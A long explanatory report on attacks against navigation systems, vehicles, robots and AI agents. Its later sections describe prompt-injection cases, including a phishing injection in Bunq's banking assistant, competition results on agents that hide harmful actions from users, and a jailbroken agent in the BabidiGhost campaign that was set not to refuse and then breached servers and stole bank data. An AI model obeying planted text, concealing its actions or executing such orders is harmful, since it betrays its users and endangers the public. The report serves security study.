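Most of the interference that ships and aircraft face today is much cruder. Aircraft in IATA's flight-data programme recorded 28.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The rate seems to have levelled off, but the programme did not yet measure spoofing separately. According to IATA (2026), airlines reported 67% more jamming incidents and 193% more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023.

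Incident reports greatly understate how often aircraft lose the GPS signal. IATA's *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (2025) counts 36,253 reports from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights, while automatic records for 2023 and 2024 show losses at more than fifty times that rate. Some of the difference arises because one flight can lose the signal several times and not every loss comes from interference.

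Interference also occurs far from any front line. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, reported an incident on 9 November 2026. In the United States, the congressional audit office (GAO) published *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* the same month. It found that spoofing, jamming and other attacks on aviation communications had delayed flights and put airport safety at risk, and concluded that the Federal Aviation Administration had more work to do on prevention.

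The effects can outlast the interference. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. A false position can also make the ground-warning system sound a "pull up" alarm over flat sea. Pilots who hear many false warnings may come to distrust a real one.

Much of the data on interference with ships comes from Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking intelligence. It counted an average of 972 affected ships a day around the Strait of Hormuz on 15–18 June 2025. In the last quarter of that year, it counted about 6,700 worldwide. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted nearly 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf within 24 hours and more than 1,650 on 7 March. It also gave a figure of "more than 1,100" for the first two weeks of the war, which doesn't fit the count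 for 7 March, so these numbers are best read as orders of magnitude.

Counts of false broadcasts rely on the automatic identification system (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their positions to one another. These counts leave out ships that have stopped broadcasting. Ship & Bunker's *Q3 Was the Most Dangerous Quarter for Global Shipping* (2026) reported that more than half of the transits through Hormuz in September 2026 did not show up on AIS.

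AIS also passes one ship's error on to others. Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* described supertankers that seemed to circle over dry land and container ships that seemed to drift through a nuclear power plant. An experienced crew can look out of the window and ignore its own ship's false position. But the ship keeps broadcasting that position, and it appears on nearby ships' charts, as Humphreys's laboratory explained in RNL's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Some false tracks look more plausible. Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reported ships that appeared to sail in straight lines towards the strait when they were not.

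The clearest case of physical damage is the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew a false position. The company called this "jamming", a word the shipping industry often uses for spoofing too. *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* (Inside GNSS) notes that the owner had not publicly confirmed the cause. Other ships in the region had seen their positions jump by as much as 6,300 kilometres, but an error of a few hundred metres near a shoal is far more dangerous because a crew could believe it.

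Few of these ships and aircraft were the intended targets. IATA names armed forces as the main source of deliberate interference with civil aviation, and Windward observed persistent jamming, intended to deter drone attacks, at all of Russia's oil export ports. Since the interference wasn't tailored to what it hit, these figures are weak evidence of how the ships and aircraft would fare against an attacker as careful as Humphreys's team. Unlike delivery drones, ships and airliners also carry people who can notice that something is wrong.

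### Taking over the controls

Spoofing makes a machine steer itself wrongly. An attacker who gets into the control link can simply give it orders.

In December 2013 the programmer Samy Kamkar released SkyJack, a drone that could find and take over other drones. It targeted popular Parrot quadcopters, which accepted commands over unencrypted Wi-Fi without checking who sent them. Their only protection was that a second pilot couldn't connect while the first was connected. SkyJack disconnected the owner and connected in their place, which let its operator fly the drone and watch through its camera. Because the weakness was in the design, every drone of that type within radio range was vulnerable.

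In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took over a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a *Wired* journalist, who had agreed to the test, was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection. That system could not send driving commands itself, but it was connected to a chip that could exchange messages with the rest of the car and accepted new software without checking a signature. After replacing the chip's software, they could send messages to the engine, brakes and steering, which acted on them because the car's internal network did not authenticate senders. They cut the car's power on the motorway and later disabled its brakes at low speed.

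Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners a software update on a USB stick. Sprint, the mobile operator, also blocked the route the pair had used to reach cars over its network. The block required no action from owners, but the update protected only those who installed it or took the car to a dealer.

Both mistakes recur in recent robots, often involving a cloud server. In March 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Go1 robot dogs from the Chinese maker Unitree contained an undocumented remote-access service. With a single key to that service, they could list 1,919 devices and reach any that were online. A service like this could also give a supplier, or its government, political leverage. In September 2025 the pair disclosed another flaw, in the Bluetooth connection used to set up several newer Unitree models, including the G1 and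 H1 humanoids. Every unit used the same built-in encryption keys, so an attacker within radio range could take full control, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

In February 2026, the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a DJI Romo robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller, and found that the credentials for that one machine gave access to about 7,000 others worldwide, including their cameras and maps of their owners' homes. DJI's server had checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which robots the customer owned. Encryption would not have helped, because the server would have decrypted the data before sending it. DJI fixed the flaw on its servers.

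### Which layers are attacked, and how faults spread

Three reviews from 2025 try to map these weaknesses across whole machines. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a review of humanoid robots by Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, draws on 89 studies. It sorts 39 attacks and 35 defences into seven layers: physical parts, sensing, data processing, the middleware that passes messages between programs, decision-making, applications, and the interface with people.

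All the attacks have some published research behind them, but researchers tested most of them on devices other than humanoids. The table gives examples.

| Layer | Attack | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Replace unsigned firmware | Industrial robot's control unit | Operator saw a false robot status |
| Data processing | Compete for processor time | OP3 humanoid | Balance control missed deadlines; robot fell |
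| Middleware | Listen to unencrypted traffic | Pepper humanoid | Camera and sound exposed |
| Decision-making | Add small errors to motion readings | Four-legged ANYmal robot | Fell in 87% of trials |
| Decision-making | Plant a hidden visual trigger in the model | Industrial robot arm | Changed its actions when it saw the trigger |
| Application | Use an interface with no login | Pepper humanoid | Cameras open; safety functions could be turned off |

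Attacks on these devices could plausibly work on humanoids that share the same parts, such as a motion sensor or a piece of middleware. The inference is weaker where the result depends on how a particular machine balances or plans. According to the paper, no major public attack on a humanoid was known when it was written.

A fault in one layer of a robot can spread to the layers above it without a second break-in. The humanoid *SoK* describes one such chain: an attacker overwrites firmware through a debugging port, the altered firmware biases the robot's estimate of its own position and movement, and the planning software then chooses actions suited to a different situation. Every program after the firmware works as designed. The *SoK* infers this chain from the robot's structure, and nobody demonstrated it from end to end.

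Such faults are hard to stop because robots act on bad data so quickly. Walking and grasping often require a correction at least every 10 milliseconds. One intrusion-prevention system tested on a service robot took about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds to react, in which time a walking robot would have made 80 to 120 corrections using bad data. That is fast enough to block a stranger who is watching through the camera, but too slow to keep a robot that has lost its balance from falling.

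The same review also gives three robots an overall security score: 79.5% for Digit, 48.9% for Unitree's G1 EDU and 39.9% for Pepper. These scores come from datasheets, official documents and expert judgement, and nobody attacked the robots to check them. The method estimates what share of each attack each defence would stop, then combines the defences as though they worked independently:

κ = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂) … (1 − ε₃₅)

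Here κ is the share of an attack that all the defences together would stop, and each ε is the share stopped by one defence. Two defences that each stop half of all attempts therefore stop 75% together. If the same stolen password defeats both, however, the true figure stays at 50%. The paper also reports that varying the inputs at random by up to 25% changed the scores by only a few points. This test shows how much small errors of judgement matter, but it can't reveal a flaw missing from the datasheets, such as an encryption key shared by every robot of a model. The paper warns against using the scores to rank robots with different abilities.

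*Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025) matches 40 attacks on drones to 43 countermeasures. The attacks range from false commands in MAVLink, a widely used drone protocol, to sound that disrupts motion sensors and tampering with chips before assembly. The paper rates each attack for severity, stealth, difficulty and other qualities. It rates GPS jamming low for both stealth and difficulty, and GPS spoofing higher for both. These ratings are again judgements, but those for jamming and spoofing agree with reports from ship and aircraft crews.

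Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, considered cars with language models on board. In their design, one AI agent talks to the passengers and remembers their preferences, and a second turns those preferences into a driving strategy. A fixed set of rules then checks that the strategy is physically safe and legal. Eslami and Yu used their own estimates to score 15 threats in six settings, from a human-driven car with a simple assistant to a self-driving car with a very capable one. Planting false memories scored 4 out of 16 in the first setting and 15 in the last.

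Small software experiments using Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, gave evidence for two of the threats. In the first experiment, a false note was added to the passenger agent's memory that the car should not exceed about 45 km/h because of minor internal problems. Across eight scenarios, including urgent trips, target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h. In the second, false roadside information, such as a lower speed limit for maintenance work, cut target speeds in all four scenarios. One fell from about 90 to 36 km/h, and one on a residential road fell from 45 to 9 km/h after the attacker added harmless-sounding "community initiatives". The safety rules approved all of these speeds because they only rejected physically dangerous driving.

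No car moved in either experiment, and the rules did not account for the risk that a car moving slowly on a fast road might be hit from behind. In the second experiment, slowing down was reasonable in itself, because a car should slow down for roadworks and this one had no way to tell a genuine message from a false one. A newer model would have the same difficulty unless the message included some proof of its origin.

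### Signed signals and second opinions

Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, that lets receivers check that navigation messages are genuine. Each message comes with a short code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The satellites publish that key about half a minute later, and the receiver uses it to check the code it has stored. A forger can then read the key too, but receivers no longer accept new messages made with it. A digital signature lets the receiver confirm that the keys belong to Galileo.

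The receiver therefore needs a roughly correct clock of its own. If an attacker can set that clock back, expired keys will work again. A more basic limit is that the code protects the message's contents but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its position. An attacker could record genuine signals and replay them with delays of zero, one and two microseconds for satellites in the east, overhead and in the west. Every code would still be valid. The receiver would mistake the extra microsecond common to all three for clock error and place itself 300 metres too far east, as in the earlier example. The service still makes spoofing harder, because delaying each satellite's signal separately is more difficult than inventing false signals. It does nothing against jamming, and it helps only receivers that can use it.

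Another defence is to compare the satellite position with one from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal. This comparison would immediately expose a jump of 6,300 kilometres, but the sensors' errors grow over time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. The software has to use satellite positions to correct this drift, so an attacker who shifts the false position slowly enough can make the spoofing look like a correction. The humanoid *SoK* cites such an attack on Baidu's Apollo driving software. Within minutes, it moved the estimated position sideways by more than 10 metres, or about three traffic lanes, while the software reported no problem.

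References that do not drift are therefore valuable. IATA tells crews to compare their position with ground radio beacons, air traffic control and what they can see. Many countries have been closing these beacons to save money. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, Careen argued for IATA that they should stay until something equally robust replaces them. Self-driving cars can check their position against lane markings and maps in a similar way, but a small drone over open water has far fewer references to use.

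Better antennas also help. A spoofer or jammer usually transmits from one place, while genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, so an antenna with several elements can reduce its sensitivity in the attacker's direction. MarineLink's *Fugro Arms Survey Fleet Against GPS Jamming After $28M Earnings Hit* (2026) reported that the Dutch survey company Fugro had begun fitting antennas and software that filter out jamming. Fugro's chief executive said the changes were already making a difference, but gave no figures. *Boeing's Approach to Mitigating the Impacts of GNSS RFI* (Thomas, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) described the company's first step, a monitor that records each aircraft's symptoms of interference and where they occurred.

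### Locks on commands, updates and internal networks

Authentication would have stopped SkyJack. If a drone accepts only commands that carry a code made with its owner's key, a stranger can still cut the connection but cannot take control. Each command also needs a counter or time stamp, or an attacker could record a genuine "land" command and send it again later. This is difficult to get right. The humanoid *SoK* cites a 2025 study that found a way to replay old messages in a security standard widely used in robots, even with its protections turned on. Authentication also proves only that a command came from someone who holds the key, so it offers no protection when every robot has the same key or when a cloud server sends valid commands on behalf of the wrong customer.

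With signed updates, the maker signs each new version of the software, and the machine refuses any version without a valid signature. This check would have blocked the step in the Jeep attack where Miller and Valasek replaced the chip's software. But an attacker who steals the signing key, or slips code into the software before the maker signs it, can send out a malicious update that every machine in the fleet will accept as genuine.

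Carmakers can also separate the entertainment network from the one that controls driving. A gateway between them lets through only a short list of messages, so the music player, for instance, can read the car's speed but cannot control the brakes. The separation is never complete, because updates and diagnostic tools have to reach both networks, and those routes need the strongest protection.

Language models could reopen the security gap between a car's entertainment system and its driving controls. The passenger agent in Eslami and Yu's design belongs on the entertainment side, since it chats, stores preferences and fetches information from outside services, but its conclusions are meant to influence how the car drives. A gateway that checks only a message's format would let through a target speed of 40 km/h whether it came from the passenger or from a memory an attacker had planted in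 the agent. Eslami and Yu point out that existing vehicle-security standards assume components behave predictably. Limiting how far the agent can change the speed and recording where each preference came from would make this manipulation harder, but neither Eslami and Yu nor anyone they cite had tested such limits in a car.

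## How are AI agents made to work for an attacker?

In Eslami and Yu's experiment, a false note in an assistant's memory was enough to lower a simulated car's target speed. Any AI agent that reads other people's text has a similar weakness. Much of an agent's work is reading such text, including emails, web pages, code and payment records, and then acting with its owner's permissions. An attacker who can insert a few sentences into that material may be able to redirect the agent without stealing a password or breaking into a server.

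### Why data can pass for a command

A language model works on a single sequence of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the unread messages in an inbox. The program around the model combines the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one sequence, and the model produces a command to open the inbox. The program fetches the messages, adds their text to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. The model then works out its next step from the whole sequence, including any messages from strangers.

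One of those messages might contain a request to forward the latest invoice to a new address. Developers mark where each part of the sequence came from and train models to give the user's words priority over text that a tool returns. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that can fail, so neither provides the boundary that David C described as missing.

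Conventional software can separate instructions from data. If a customer registers under the name "Delete all orders", a well-written shop program still treats those words as a name, because it fixed the database command before the name arrived. A language model receives instructions and data through the same input.

Developers also cannot simply train a model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because a user may want the agent to follow the steps in a manual or do what a colleague's email asks. Whether the agent should forward an invoice, for example, depends on who sent the message and what the user intended, and the model has to infer both from text that the attacker partly wrote.

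### Outsiders and users

A prompt injection is direct if the agent's own user types it and indirect if an outsider plants it in something the agent will read. A user "jailbreaks" a model by talking it out of its safety rules. In one test scenario, the developer told a shopping agent in its instructions that its user was 14 years old, and the person playing the user had to get the agent to buy a gun.

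The victim of an indirect injection is often the user, who would stop the agent if anything looked wrong, so asking for confirmation before a payment can help. Confirmation is useless against a direct injection because the user is the attacker and will approve the payment. However, the company running the agent can usually identify the account behind a direct injection and close it, whereas anyone who can send an email or post a review may have planted an indirect one.

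### A phishing message inside a banking app

In a test at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, an attacker needed very little access. Bunq's app includes an AI assistant that answers questions about a customer's account. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sends the victim €0.02 and writes the injection in the transfer's description field, where people normally put something like "rent for May". When the victim later asks the assistant for recent transactions, it retrieves the records and passes them, including the injection, to the language model.

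In the demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a fake request to log in again. The request appeared in the bank's own app, which a phishing email can only imitate, and could refer to the customer's real transactions. Making the assistant read-only, with no permission to move money, would not have prevented the attack, because a customer who believed the request would hand over their login details.

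Bunq had filters against injections, but they failed because the attackers had worded the text to resemble ordinary transaction data, without the stock phrases that filters look for. The description seemed harmless on its own and became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and the other records.

Vissers and Van hamme wrote the account for Blue41, the security firm that found the flaw and helped Bunq fix it, so they had a commercial interest in showing that ordinary filters are not enough. They tested the fixes with the bank and reported that they worked. They gave no success rate, so the case shows that the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked. Transfers to 10,000 customers would cost €200, although the attacker would need their account numbers and the bank might notice so many unusual payments.

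### The 2025 competition

Public competitions measure how often attacks succeed, which single cases can't show. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the company Gray Swan AI hosted in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as a medical assistant with access to patients' records, without knowing which model they faced. An attack succeeded if it made the agent break its developer's rules in a specified way. Automated judges scored the entries, and human experts could review disputed decisions.

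The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Success rates were also measured per user session, which could contain many attempts. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was wider for forbidden actions than for forbidden answers, with indirect injections producing forbidden actions in 36.8% of sessions and direct ones in 4.2%.

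The nearly fivefold difference between indirect and direct attacks did not come from a controlled comparison. Participants chose their own methods, and one of the four categories of violation has no figure for indirect attacks. A real difference would still be unsurprising, because developers had spent years training chatbots to refuse improper requests from users, while hostile text inside a tool's output was a newer problem.

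Every model failed repeatedly in every kind of task. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. With ten tries per task, most models broke the rules on nearly all tasks. Each attack had already worked against at least one model, so the result applies to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, which is realistic once such attacks circulate.

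### Attacks that the user does not notice

A user who sees an agent do something strange may be able to undo the damage, so participants in a second Gray Swan competition generally also had to hide the attack from the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one scenario, the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. To succeed, a planted marketing email must make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user notices nothing wrong and misses the deadline.

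The competition used 41 scenarios. Some agents worked with tools such as email or shopping services, some wrote code, and some operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether its final answer showed any sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

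The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing these rates with the 27.1% from 2025 doesn't show progress, because Dziemian and colleagues counted attempts rather than sessions and used a stricter test of success. Per attempt, the two competitions' overall success rates are close, at 3.4% and 3.2%, although the earlier competition's figure includes direct attacks.

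Many attacks caused the harm but failed to hide it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer concealed the action in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5's answers concealed 23.7% of its harmful actions, so it must have taken them in roughly 2% of attempts, four times the headline figure. An attacker who wants an irreversible payment may not care whether the user notices a minute later, so the relevant figure for that attacker is the rate of harmful actions, concealed or not.

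Some attacks also worked on models they were not written for. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never succeeded on Opus. One group of nearly identical texts, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A criminal could therefore develop an attack on a strong model and expect it to work on many weaker ones, without knowing which model a victim uses.

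More capable models were not reliably safer. A model's score on a hard science test correlated only weakly (−0.31) with how often attacks against it succeeded, and the correlation could easily have arisen by chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. Training choices seem to matter more than general ability.

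All 13 models date from 2025 and now belong to an earlier generation, so their exact rates are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. In the reruns, the selected attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% of the time but on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, only 16% of the time. This comparison favours the newer model, because the set included attacks that participants had developed against 2.5 Pro and none developed against 3 Pro. The organisers had also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, while many agents now run with it on. Reasoning made a small difference for Kimi K2, where the selected attacks worked 30% of the time with it and 35% without.

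The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which also helped design the scenarios. This is a reason for some caution about the ranking, although participants saw only anonymised model names and two government institutes received the full data.

### What a rate of 0.5% means

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 has a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. That chance reaches 50% after 139 attempts, or after eight at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%.

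The competition's results show that attempts were not independent in this way. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Uneven effort may explain part of the difference, but most likely the model resisted well in most tasks and poorly in a few. An attacker needs only one task in which an agent is easy to manipulate, and an average success rate can hide such a task.

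The rate also counts attempts made while developing an attack, and most of the 12,000 attempts were failed drafts. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that they had originally beaten, at least half worked again. A criminal with access to the same model can test drafts at little cost, without alerting a victim, and send out only the version that works. If the victim's agent and inbox resemble the criminal's test, the attack's chance of success is then closer to one in two than one in 200.

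That condition is one reason the competition rates are not real-world frequencies. The agent always read the participants' text. Participants could also read the whole conversation their text would enter, knew exactly which action to cause, and saw at once how the agent responded. A real attacker may not know whether the victim uses an agent at all, let alone which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that have to work in a single turn. That is fair given how much the participants knew, but less so given their effort, because a state or a criminal group could spend more than a contest with $40,000 in prizes. The concealment rule also lowered the rates.

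How often agents are compromised in practice also depends on how many attacks there are. If one email in 100,000 contains an injection and 0.5% of injections work, one email in 20 million would compromise an agent. The risk would be much higher than this average for a company that attackers targeted with 1,000 carefully tested emails.

### Planted instructions on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, measured how often web pages contain instructions aimed at AI systems. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 copy of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and similar pages. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found about 3,300 more through targeted searches of two databases of internet-connected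 servers, for a total of roughly 15,300.

Few of the instructions appear to have been written by thieves. Site operators had placed 78% of them on their own sites. Another 20% were in material that others had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in users' comments and similar contributions. The table shows the instructions' apparent purposes. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

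| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | Make it return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Forbid use of the page for training |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | Make an automated applicant include a telltale word |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace the current task with another |
| Improve a reputation or ranking | 1,521 | Demand a positive review |
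| Steal data | 13 | Ask for secrets available to the agent |

Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that copy their pages. An owner who makes a scraper return nonsense interferes with someone else's machine, but may do so to protect work that the scraper's operator had no permission to take. Others can use the same method for sabotage, and a model that reads the page cannot reliably tell which purpose it serves.

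Almost nine in ten of the instructions were invisible to a person looking at the page. Many were in the technical headers that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display. Others were in tiny type or in the same colour as the background. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then.

To test whether the instructions worked, the team took 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, which were supplied in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The highest success rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text and 1.1% for the page's HTML code. Reducing a page to plain text removes the signs that a sentence was hidden, so the sentence looks like any other part of the article. An even fuller version of the page, which included the server's headers,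 had a rate of 0.2%, but in about a quarter of those runs the input was too long and the model produced no usable summary.

In six runs, the model flagged the planted instruction but followed it anyway. A warning in an agent's answer therefore does not prove that the agent is still doing what its user asked.

These models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the 8% is not the rate at which web agents would carry out a harmful action. The count of planted instructions is also a minimum, because the search relied on known English phrases and public pages. It would have missed the Bunq injection, which avoided stock wording and sat in a private payment record. A malicious site can also show an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, after their own snapshot.

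### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

People disagree about how much the AI mattered. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the lesson is more about the access companies give their own AI tools than about any new capability of the attackers. This seems to fit the known facts better, because fake recruiters were deceiving employees long before AI agents existed. The tool was still important, because a plan with several necessary steps fails if any one of them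 fails. For the same reason, nobody can attribute one share of the $6.3 billion to the interviews and another to the AI.

An attacker can hijack an AI tool with planted text, a stolen login or altered code, and it is unclear from the word "hijacked" which method the thieves used. The theft would involve prompt injection only if they used planted text.

### One operator and 1,801 orders

In the best-documented criminal campaign of the autumn, the criminal gave orders to an AI agent whose safety limits someone had removed, and used no planted text. This counts as manipulation because those limits protect the public. SOCRadar, a company that sells cyber threat information, reconstructed the campaign in two reports in November 2026 and named the operator BabidiGhost. The operator had left the orders, the agent's settings and the stolen data on a server open to the internet.

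ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn't* (2026) summarises the first report. Over nine days, the operator typed 1,801 orders in everyday French, and the agent turned them into 5,779 requests to its language model. The model refused only 41 times, because a file instructed it not to refuse and a program escalated when it did. The agent wrote the scanning programs, the attack code and the scripts that copied data out. The operator had trouble finding the resulting files. *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes one order, which was for 13 files of 1,000 records with bank account numbers, "nice and tidy".

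The agent went after more than 50 targets, mainly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. Of the 14 that SOCRadar studied closely, the agent had fully breached two, partly breached three, failed to breach four, and done only reconnaissance on five. It got in through old, known weaknesses, such as unpatched software and a weak administrator password. Login codes from a second device stopped 11 of its scripts, and none of the 49 bank servers it found accepted connections from unapproved addresses. A cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts, according to Faisal.

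The second report, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026), describes a larger operation. In four weeks, the agent took over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program for displaying business data. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) adds that the agent had targeted 19,979 servers, succeeding with about one in 18, and that the recorded bill for the language model was about $27, or less than three cents per captured server. At such prices, an attacker has little reason to pick targets carefully, so small organisations can no longer assume they are too unimportant to attack. The operator also sent fake tax fines by email, 7,647 of which reached people in Belgium.

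The harm to individuals was greatest in Flanders, where the attacker broke into a company that supplies software for recycling centres. The Brussels Times' *Biggest cyberattack in Flanders yet* (2026) reported that the attack affected up to 1.2 million people in 82 municipalities. A day later, The Brussels Times' *Hackers steal data on 1.2 million Flemish residents* (2026) raised the number of municipalities to more than 120. The stolen records include national register and bank account numbers, which criminals can use for years to make fake messages convincing. Federalna's *Veliki cyber napad u Belgiji* (2026), relaying the Belgian broadcaster VRT, reported that some of the data was already on sale but had no known buyer.

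Here too, people disagree about how much to blame AI. The security expert Eddy Willems told The Brussels Times that the biggest mistake was protecting sensitive data with only a password. A skilled attacker could have exploited the same weaknesses without an agent, and the targets with stronger logins withstood the attack. But this operator was unskilled and would probably have managed little without the agent, which supplied the missing skill and kept trying thousands of possible ways in. Skilled groups may also gain from agents. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes another exposed server, from which attackers had used AI agents to breach three payment processors and steal the details of 737,793 cards.

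On 14 November, the model's provider revoked the key that gave BabidiGhost's agent access to the model, and the activity on the first server stopped. The second server's records show that the operation continued. The operator had reportedly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which also publishes models that anyone can download. Someone who runs such a model on their own hardware needs no key, so no provider can shut the agent off.

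## How does human behaviour around machines create openings?

BabidiGhost's provider could cut off the agent because every request to the model carried a customer's key. A delivery robot has no such check on the people around it. Anyone can stand in front of it, wave at it or lie to it, and they rarely know who sent it.

### A public without passwords

Security engineers usually begin by authenticating people, or checking who they are. They have learned to plan for dishonest employees and for hostile users, such as someone tampering with a cash machine. But Anderson and Shumailov pointed out in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) that engineers have mostly avoided thinking about the public. In Naples or Delhi, people walk into traffic with a raised hand and expect it to slow down. A robotaxi there cannot authenticate every driver it meets, let alone every animal,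 so it can only stop or edge forward while sounding its horn.

A robot cannot reliably infer what someone intends from knowing who they are. A registered customer may be about to kick it, while a stranger may only want to get past. Anderson and Shumailov therefore argue that communicating intent may become more important than communicating identity, which they would keep mainly for investigations and courts. People judge one another's intent from posture, eye contact and small changes of speed, but robots are poor at reading and giving such cues. On a pavement in Berkeley, a food-delivery robot sped up and kept bumping into Shumailov until he stepped off the pavement to escape. He had no way to signal that he felt threatened, and the robot's screen showed a smiling face throughout.

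### The crossing game

Designers generally program robots to stop for people, and anyone who knows this can exploit it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) analyses the problem using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The players here are a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. The table gives invented figures for the seconds each side loses, with the pedestrian's loss first. It counts a collision as a million seconds (about 12 days), which greatly understates the loss from a death but is enough for the example.

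| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, 5 | 1,000,000, 1,000,000 |
| Pedestrian waits | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |

A pedestrian who waits for a car to pass loses five seconds. If being hit counts as a loss of 1,000,000 seconds and the car fails to yield with probability *q*, a pedestrian who crosses loses an average of 1,000,000 × *q* seconds, so crossing is better only if *q* is below one in 200,000. Human drivers are drunk, distracted or aggressive often enough that pedestrians usually wait, even where they have the right of way. If a car always yields, *q* is zero, so the pedestrian's best choice is to cross every time, and the car loses five seconds at every encounter.

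Millard-Ball's argument holds only if the car has seen the pedestrian and has room to brake. Under those conditions, self-driving cars could become so slow in dense city centres that people prefer to walk or cycle. In response, cities might put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws more strictly, or give pedestrians more of the street. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reached a similar result by comparing the time a car needs to arrive with the time a person needs to cross. Since autonomous vehicles tend to slow down near people, crossing was more often the better choice.

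Most of these pedestrians would only be trying to cross the road. But a robber who steps in front of a car can also be more confident that it will stop if it is a robotaxi, because a human driver might panic and accelerate.

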